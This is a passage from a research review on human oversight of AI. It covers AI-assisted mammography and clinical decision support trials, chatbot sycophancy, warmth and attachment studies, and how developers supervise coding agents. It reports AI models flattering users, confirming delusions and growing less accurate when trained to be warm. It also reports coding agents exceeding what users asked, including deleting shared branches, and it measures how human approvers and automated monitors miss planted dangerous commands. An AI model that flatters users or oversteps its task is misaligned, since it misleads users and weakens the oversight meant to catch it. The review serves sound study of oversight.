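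Many of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may spare women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused harm, which would make them overdiagnoses. Hernström and colleagues looked for signs of overdiagnosis and found few. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of these were the most aggressive grade, and the least aggressive grade did not increase. The next round of screening would be a better test, because a program that finds cancers early should leave fewer to find later.

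### Which part of the arrangement worked

Screening in the AI group combined the rule for second readings, the visible scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the highest-risk women. In addition, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. The trial compared this combination with ordinary double reading, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Measuring each part's effect would require more groups, such as one in which the score set the number of readers but the radiologists never saw it.

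Radiologists probably found the additional cancers because of the information the program gave them. Cutting second readings explains the reduced workload, but it should lower detection, if anything. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women.

Older software that only marked suspicious areas on mammograms increased false positives, and in one study it raised detection of in situ cancers by 34% without finding more invasive ones. The MASAI trial used a much better program and showed marks on only about 30% of scans.

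The scores may have helped by changing how suspicious the radiologists were. Lång and colleagues wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI." In the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 scans that scored 10 and about one in 5,000 that scored 7 or less. A radiologist who knows the score can suspect cancer more readily in scans where it is more common, which can reduce both missed cancers and false alarms compared with using one cut-off for every scan.

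The radiologists did not simply obey the program. They recalled only 39% of the women with the very-high-risk flag, despite their instructions. If they had obeyed it, this plan could have gone wrong. Among the first 80,000 women, 136 of the 189 they recalled with this flag had cancer. It is harder to tell whether low scores made them careless, because a cancer missed in a low-scoring scan comes to light only later, but interval cancers overall did not increase.

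Other studies give a rough idea of how much it matters whether radiologists see the AI's findings while they read scans. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists could not see these findings as they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that scans above a set risk score went to a meeting of radiologists even if no radiologist had flagged them. Hernström and colleagues report that ScreenTrustCAD and a Hungarian study found 4% to 5% more cancers than double reading, compared with 29% more in MASAI. They suggest that the software and the way radiologists used it could both explain the difference.

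The radiologists may also have improved with practice. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial, which implies that it was more than 50% higher among the last 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the program and came to trust it as they learned which recalled women had cancer. But those 26,000 women had only about 150 cancers in total, too few to rule out chance.

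A hospital that copies the arrangement today would probably use newer software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 of an AI model gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, the version number used in MASAI. Under the same rule, more of these cancers would get two readers. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. The hospital would also need experienced radiologists, since 14 of MASAI's 16 had more than five years of experience in breast imaging.

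### Penda Health: the AI as reviewer

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, the clinician makes the decision and an AI tool checks it. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o.

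When a clinician finishes part of a patient's record, such as the diagnosis, AI Consult checks what they have written so far. It shows a green check mark if it finds no problem, and a yellow bell if it has advice, which the clinician can ignore. If it finds a likely serious error, it shows a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave their decision unchanged.

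Penda arrived at this design through trial and error. In the previous version, clinicians had to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The team then considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The green check mark was also useful because, without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming.

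From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Approximate error rates for the main study period, which began in March, can be calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
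|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

These are meaningful gains, but the physicians judged care from records without seeing the patients. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes than those without it, about 600 characters compared with 490. Some of the improvement may therefore be in what clinicians wrote down rather than what they did, especially for history-taking, where the reduction in errors was largest. The physicians also disagreed a good deal about what counted as an error, although such noise usually hides a difference rather than creating one. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

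The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where AI Consult's last verdict on the treatment was red and in 34% of visits where it was green. A clinician who takes the green check mark as approval of the plan would therefore be wrong about a third of the time by the physicians' standard.

### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

In the first month, clinicians had training and the alerts, but these made little difference. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red," meaning that at least one problem was still red at the last check. It ran the tool silently for the other clinicians for comparison. At the start, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red.

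Penda then began what it calls active deployment. A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others, and managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Clinicians also learned how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues', which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the rest. Clinicians with AI Consult made 4% fewer treatment errors than the rest in the first month, a difference that could be chance, and 13% fewer afterward. They made 6% fewer diagnostic errors in the first month and 16% fewer afterward.

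Korom and colleagues conclude that active deployment was a key reason for the tool's success. It probably was, but Penda also made the software faster in that first month. Researchers who sat with clinicians had found that responses were often too slow to be useful, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. No group got the faster software without the coaching, so the study cannot separate their effects.

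The coaching could also have encouraged clinicians to edit their notes just to change an alert's color. An alert turns green or yellow if the clinician changes the treatment, but it may also do so if they only add a sentence to the notes. The independent ratings improved too, which suggests that clinicians did more than reword their notes, but the physicians who gave those ratings, like the tool, saw only the written record.

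The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, because acting on the advice took time. A busier clinic might not be able to spare the extra three minutes per patient.

### Did patients get better?

When Penda phoned patients roughly a week later, about 60% did not respond. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

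A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), focused on patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis.

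Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% of those without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The busiest clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other.

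The trial found no clear benefit, but it could have missed a modest one because Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

As in the first study, the written record improved. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. But most errors that these reviews find have no visible effect within two weeks. Physicians in the first study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, whereas in the trial, treatment failed for one patient in 50. A tool that prevents many errors may therefore have few treatment failures to prevent.

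Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The physician panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified 72% of the time. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it may show the effect of AI Consult when a clinic installs it without encouraging clinicians to use it.

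The comparison group may have benefited from AI Consult too. The trial started in the same clinics four days after the first study ended, so many clinicians in the comparison group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. If they had learned from it, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

### Colonoscopy and deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided skill after regular work with AI. A trial that compares doctors with and without AI can miss it, because the harm appears only when a doctor who is used to the AI has to work without it.

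Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling at four centers in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the live video. The centers introduced it at the end of 2021 as part of another trial, in which the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so doctors who had begun using it still did some colonoscopies without it.

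The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Chance is unlikely to explain this drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

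It is less clear that the AI caused the drop. The study had no comparison centers that went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop, but patients may have differed in other ways, such as their reason for having the examination. The doctors may also have been busier, since the study counted 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one.

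The results with the AI switched on are a further reason for doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, which is also below the unaided rate of 28.4% from before they had the AI. If the AI helped and nothing else had changed, the rate should have been higher than before. Perhaps the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. The difference is small enough to be chance, so it is only weak evidence.

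Even if the AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors used to a program pointing out growths may search less actively when it is off, and they might recover the habit after a week or two without it. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over thousands of examinations. Testing the same doctors again after a break from the AI would help distinguish a lapse in attention from a lasting loss of skill. Randomly assigning some doctors to work without AI throughout would control for most other explanations.

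MASAI offers indirect evidence on whether using AI weakens radiologists' unaided reading. Its radiologists switched between reading with and without AI for 20 months. If the AI had weakened their unaided reading, detection in the comparison group should have fallen, which would also have made the AI look better than it was. But without AI they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, the same as the program's rate before the trial. Regular practice without AI may have protected their skills, as Bainbridge hoped a period of manual control in each shift would do for plant operators. However, two readers checked each scan in the comparison group, which could hide a small decline in either one.

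Agweyu and colleagues cite the Polish study when they warn that relying on AI could erode clinicians' skills. In Penda's first study, however, clinicians seem to have learned from AI Consult to avoid errors before the alert appeared. The share of visits in which the tool first rated at least one part of the record red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. This is weaker evidence than a test of clinicians working without the tool, since AI Consult itself rated the records and clinicians may have learned what to write to avoid a red rating.

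The way each AI is used could explain why one group might learn while the other forgets. AI Consult gives feedback, with a reason, after the clinician has made a decision. The colonoscopy program marks growths while the doctor is still looking for them, so the doctor does less of the searching. No one has yet shown that this difference matters, but it would be worth testing before choosing when an AI should give its input.

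### Rare failures

Trials like these reveal problems that laboratory tasks leave out. Unlike a participant judging recorded cases on a laptop, a clinician may have already told a patient to go to the pharmacy, or may have to wait for a slow connection while other patients queue. Laboratory participants also have little choice but to look at the AI's output, whereas at Penda the main difficulty at first was getting clinicians to act on it.

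Even a large trial provides little evidence about rare, serious failures. In the 2026 Penda trial, 33 patients were hospitalized or died, and reviewers linked none of these events to AI Consult. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, finding zero linked events is still compatible with a true rate of about one serious harm per 1,560 patients. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so that rate would mean more than 250 harmed patients annually. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospitalizations and deaths.

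Safety reviews can be a more direct way to look for danger, but their results depend on the reviewers. Penda's own team checked 100 uses of the earlier, on-request version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by several of the researchers who ran the later trial, covered 1,469 records from July to September 2024, also before the redesign. Its physician panel found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. If that rate had applied to Penda's 100 cases, the chance of finding none would have been about 3 in 10,000. The two groups must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of cases.

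Individual cases can show how a failure happens, though not how often. During Penda's first study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had AI Consult. The tool had produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again, but at that early stage alerts did not appear reliably on the screen, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. A young adult with chest pain also died after seeing a clinician in the other group, where the tool ran silently and produced red alerts that no one could see. In both cases the model had flagged the danger, so a test of the model alone would have counted them as successes.

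Rare benefits are just as hard to measure. A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. One such case among thousands of visits would barely change a trial's averages, even if it mattered a great deal to the family.

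## Studies of how a chatbot's manner affects reliance and attachment

Most people who use a chatbot have no one else checking its answers. The risks in NIST's definition that mainly apply to them are anthropomorphizing, over-reliance and emotional entanglement. All three depend partly on the chatbot's manner: how sure it sounds, how readily it agrees, how warm it is and whether it claims to have feelings. Developers can change any of these through training or instructions. Experiments that vary one feature at a time give the best evidence of how each affects users.

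### Expressed confidence

Researchers can measure the effect of wording alone by leaving out the answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 25 people each saw 106 trivia questions with only the start of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and said whether they would rely on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have shown that uncertain language can change how much people rely on a language model.

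Relying on a chatbot less is an improvement only if people become more selective. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people less confident in AI answers and less likely to accept them, but no more accurate. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a user accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. The user accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If the chatbot hedges every answer and the user accepts only 60%, those numbers fall to 48 and 12. The user accepts 6 fewer wrong answers but also 24 fewer right ones, and a fifth of the answers they accept are still wrong. Hedging would help more if the chatbot hedged mainly on its wrong answers.

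Even doubting an AI at the right times may not help a user who has no better source of answers. In another experiment in the same paper, people accepted more of an AI's recommendations when it displayed high confidence, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases in which the AI had low confidence.

The paper also reports that the accuracy people have observed affects acceptance more than stated confidence does. But many chatbot users never find out whether an answer was right, so they have little besides its wording to judge it by. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when they only weakly support an answer.

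### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a chatbot's excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy." Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested its effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the first two, participants imagined being someone an online community had judged to be at fault in a conflict. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

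The table shows the difference between agreeable and critical replies on seven-point scales. "Willingness to repair" covers apologizing, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behavior.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
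| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

People also preferred the agreeable replies. In the live chats, they rated these replies 9% higher for quality and their likelihood of returning to the chatbot 13% higher. Participants who imagined a conflict wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

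These experiments had no neutral chatbot. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the live chats used GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The differences in the table therefore combine the effects of approval and disapproval. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

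The live chats also did not establish who had been right, so a chatbot instructed to condemn everyone may have persuaded some people to apologize for things they had no reason to regret. The experiment clearly shows that a chatbot's agreement affects how people judge their own conduct, but it does not show how often those judgments get worse as a result.

Researchers tested 11 commercial models between March and August 2025 and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of a set of conflicts chosen because an online community had blamed the user. Newer models may behave differently.

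A friendly, humanlike style had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for explicit warnings. However, warnings did reduce the influence of a biased AI in the simulated medical task described earlier. People may find flattering advice harder to discount because they already want to believe it.

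### Warmth and claims to feelings

Training a model to sound warmer can make its answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They compared each model with its original version on questions with known answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

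The warm models' error rate was furthest above the originals' when the message also said that the user was sad. The gap was then 11.9 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for the same questions without personal context. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models to be cold, using the same conversations. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone is unlikely to have caused the errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem.

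This study tested models without users. The average rise in errors across the tasks was 7.4 points, so a user who caught half of a model's errors would be left with about four more wrong answers per 100 questions. Warmth could also lead users to catch a smaller share of errors. But in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection after talking to an AI, whether or not it was warm or personalized. The evidence that warmth makes answers worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people accept them.

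In *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of synthetic companion conversations, people in the United States rated the chatbot lower on likability and trust when it claimed a human kind of relationship with the user. They also liked it less when it pointed out that it was an AI. They were reacting to short examples, and people who talk to the same chatbot every day might come to feel differently.

### A month with a more or less friendly chatbot

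In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers adjusted its manner with a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity while it writes. They varied the pattern's strength and direction to make five versions, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. The friendlier versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed interest in the user.

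Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a version, and to either emotional or political topics. The table compares the friendlier versions with the colder ones. The differences are in points on 100-point scales, except in the last row.

| Outcome | Difference with friendlier versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
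| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Belief that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |

The friendlier versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. But sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and rose faster among people using the friendlier versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the separation of "liking" from "wanting" in addiction research, where a person keeps seeking something they enjoy less and less.

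The study classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less. It estimates that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a friendlier version rather than a colder one. Trends in four weeks of ratings are noisy, so some of the 23% were probably classified this way by chance. Most of the increase in sadness also came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Missing a pleasant daily conversation is a mild form of attachment, and for most people it is not necessarily harmful.

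Most effects peaked in the moderately friendly version, so more friendliness did not always mean more attachment. People also liked the most intense version less. On the researchers' scale, the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to the version with the strongest effects. Developers who follow only users' first impressions could end up close to that version.

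### The OpenAI and MIT study

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They did not control how long people chatted beyond the minimum.

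The paper's best-known result is that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent. Amount of use is the only factor in this list that participants chose themselves, so the table separates this result from the randomized comparisons. Loneliness is measured on a scale from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Comparison | What determined it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice and text | Random assignment | With voice, loneliness 0.04 lower and dependence 0.07 lower |
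| Engaging voice and text | Random assignment | With voice, loneliness 0.03 lower and dependence 0.11 lower |
| Personal and open-ended topics | Random assignment | With personal topics, loneliness 0.03 higher and dependence 0.06 lower |
| More and less time per day | Participants' choice | With more time, more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less socializing |
| Start and end of the study | No group without a chatbot | At the end, slightly less loneliness and slightly less socializing |

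Heavy use could have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier could have chatted more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, which helps, but not for events during the month. If a participant's relationship ended in the second week, both their loneliness and their time with the chatbot might have risen. A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning people to different amounts of use.

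Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, barely more than the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a companion.

Even the randomized comparisons, which found only tiny differences, may be biased. The researchers adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot, but the assigned version affected that time. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who chats for six minutes by text may want company more than someone who chats that long with an engaging voice, so comparing the two could make voice look better for people than it is.

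The topic results suggest that impersonal conversations can also create attachment. People given personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything. Among people who chatted for longer, those given non-personal topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, were more dependent. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to depend on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving rather than emotional support.

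OpenAI also examined ordinary ChatGPT use in a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Most of the users it sampled had fairly neutral or practical conversations, but a small group of very heavy users often had emotional ones, so an average over all users would describe that group poorly.

### Evidence of benefit

People often feel better after talking to a companion chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants' loneliness fell by about 7.6 points over a conversation, from an average of 36.6 before it. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week of the study, and people underestimated how much the chatbot would help. Part of the weekly decline may have come from the study's daily check-ins, which could themselves have felt caring.

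Longer trials have not found that this relief lasts. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of using Replika, a popular companion chatbot, with three weeks of playing games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. A trial of that size could miss a small benefit or harm.

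Kirk and colleagues found the same difference between short-term and long-term effects in a single study. The friendlier versions improved mood during a conversation by 2.5 points more than the colder ones, but made no detectable difference to emotional or social health after a month. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, possibly because the political conversations did people some good. A chat can make someone less lonely for an evening without giving them more friends, so the short and long studies do not contradict each other.

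Surveys and other observational studies give a more worrying picture of committed users. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites research that links companion use to greater loneliness on average. It also cites an analysis of an online community for people with AI partners, which documented emotional dependence and grief when a company replaced a model. Like the heavy-use result, these studies cannot establish cause and effect. But trials cannot easily test the harm of losing a chatbot, because it would be unethical to make people deeply attached to one and then take it away.

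In a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most common reasons for continuing to use them were enjoyment and curiosity about chatbots. The report finds no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, but it notes a lack of systematic studies.

### When users hand over their judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader kind of over-reliance in ordinary use of the company's chatbot, Claude. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential," the potential for a conversation to leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that do not reflect their own values.

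One AI model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A second rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three measures.

| Measure | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or fabricates information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks Claude to judge right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgment |
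| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

The combined rate of moderate and severe cases varied widely by subject: about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, 5% for health care and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. In some conversations, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and when to send them, and came back for the next message after each reply.

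In most conversations with reality distortion, Claude's main fault was validating what users already believed rather than inventing something false. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, which Claude could know only from the user's account. These conversations resemble the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, in which agreeable replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective.

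These figures measure potential harm, since someone who asks for a breakup message may get one that says exactly what they mean. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since a user who regrets a message may never tell Claude. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone was asking for instructions every day in new chats.

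The severity ratings are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but moderate and severe are only one level apart, so this check is weak evidence that the severe rate is accurate. The results also come from one company's users and from that company's own analysis of private data.

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, to find out how users felt about such conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential on any of the three measures got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The ratings don't show whether users liked being told what to do or liked something else about those conversations, because users didn't see a less directive reply for comparison.

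Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users seemed to have acted against their own values got fewer thumbs up than average, often because those users had expressed regret. But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still got more than average. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but ratings may also reward a chatbot for misleading people who never find out.

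Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial conversations designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgment. Picking the replies that the model scored highest did not substantially change the share of replies that did this. This suggests that training with that model would neither make the problem much worse nor fix it.

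## Usage records and tests of people supervising coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. Its supervisor is usually the developer who gave it the task. An agent's wrong command can do harm as soon as it runs, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if someone believes it.

Developers supervise agents in three main ways. They can approve each action, so that the agent has to ask before deleting a folder, for example. They can approve a plan, which the agent then carries out with few further requests. Or they can let the agent run, watch its output and interrupt if something looks wrong. Developers who approve actions or plans are said to be "in the loop", and those who watch are "on the loop". Many also check the finished code, but it may not show that the agent deleted a database or leaked a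 password.

The makers of coding agents can record every request and answer, so they have far more data on supervision than any hospital trial has. These records show what people approved, but finding out whether they should have approved it usually takes a test with known right answers.

### What approval rates show

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as they approve many routine actions.

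A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful developer who blocks 9 of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 20 harmless ones approves 97.1% of all requests. A developer who rejects 3% at random, without reading any, approves almost the same share but catches only 3% of dangerous requests on average, and will probably catch none of these 10.

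Dangerous requests are probably rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents built on the company's models and classed only 0.8% as irreversible.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' response to Claude's plans, which they reject 39% of the time. This suggests that people read plans, but the two figures are hard to compare. A plan covers a whole task, and a developer may reject it because they prefer another approach, whereas a single command leaves less to disagree about. One task can also produce dozens of prompts. If each had an independent 3% chance of rejection, a task with 16 prompts would have a 39% chance of at least one rejection.

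Better evidence of fatigue comes from people who have switched the prompts off. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to pre-approve some shell commands, and these rules were often broad enough to allow almost anything.

Some developers also report paying less attention over time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read permission requests carefully and 34% said they had become less careful. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something," which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

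### The planted-command test

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test that measured the catch rate directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even when the tester approved the command.

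The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI classifier that blocks actions it classifies as risky, caught 937 of the same commands (89%).

The published figures also suggest that the testers would have added little to the automated check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed (about 5%), compared with 15% of those it caught. This is the problem of shared mistakes described earlier. Together, a tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

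Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's catch rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognize. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached 50 prompts sooner. If so, part of the decline occurred because those testers made up more of the later results.

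The test could understate how well developers protect their own work, because none of the testers' own data was at risk and someone who knows a project is artificial has less reason to worry about deleting it. But it could also overstate this, because the commands were clearly dangerous and real ones can be much harder to judge. For example, Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" and tried to delete copies on a shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones.

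Anthropic does not give a false alarm rate for the testers or the automated check in this experiment, so readers cannot tell from the catch rates alone which made better decisions overall. The best substitute is from March, when an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. That version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote at the time that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the check was "arguably a regression."

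Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, they also don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

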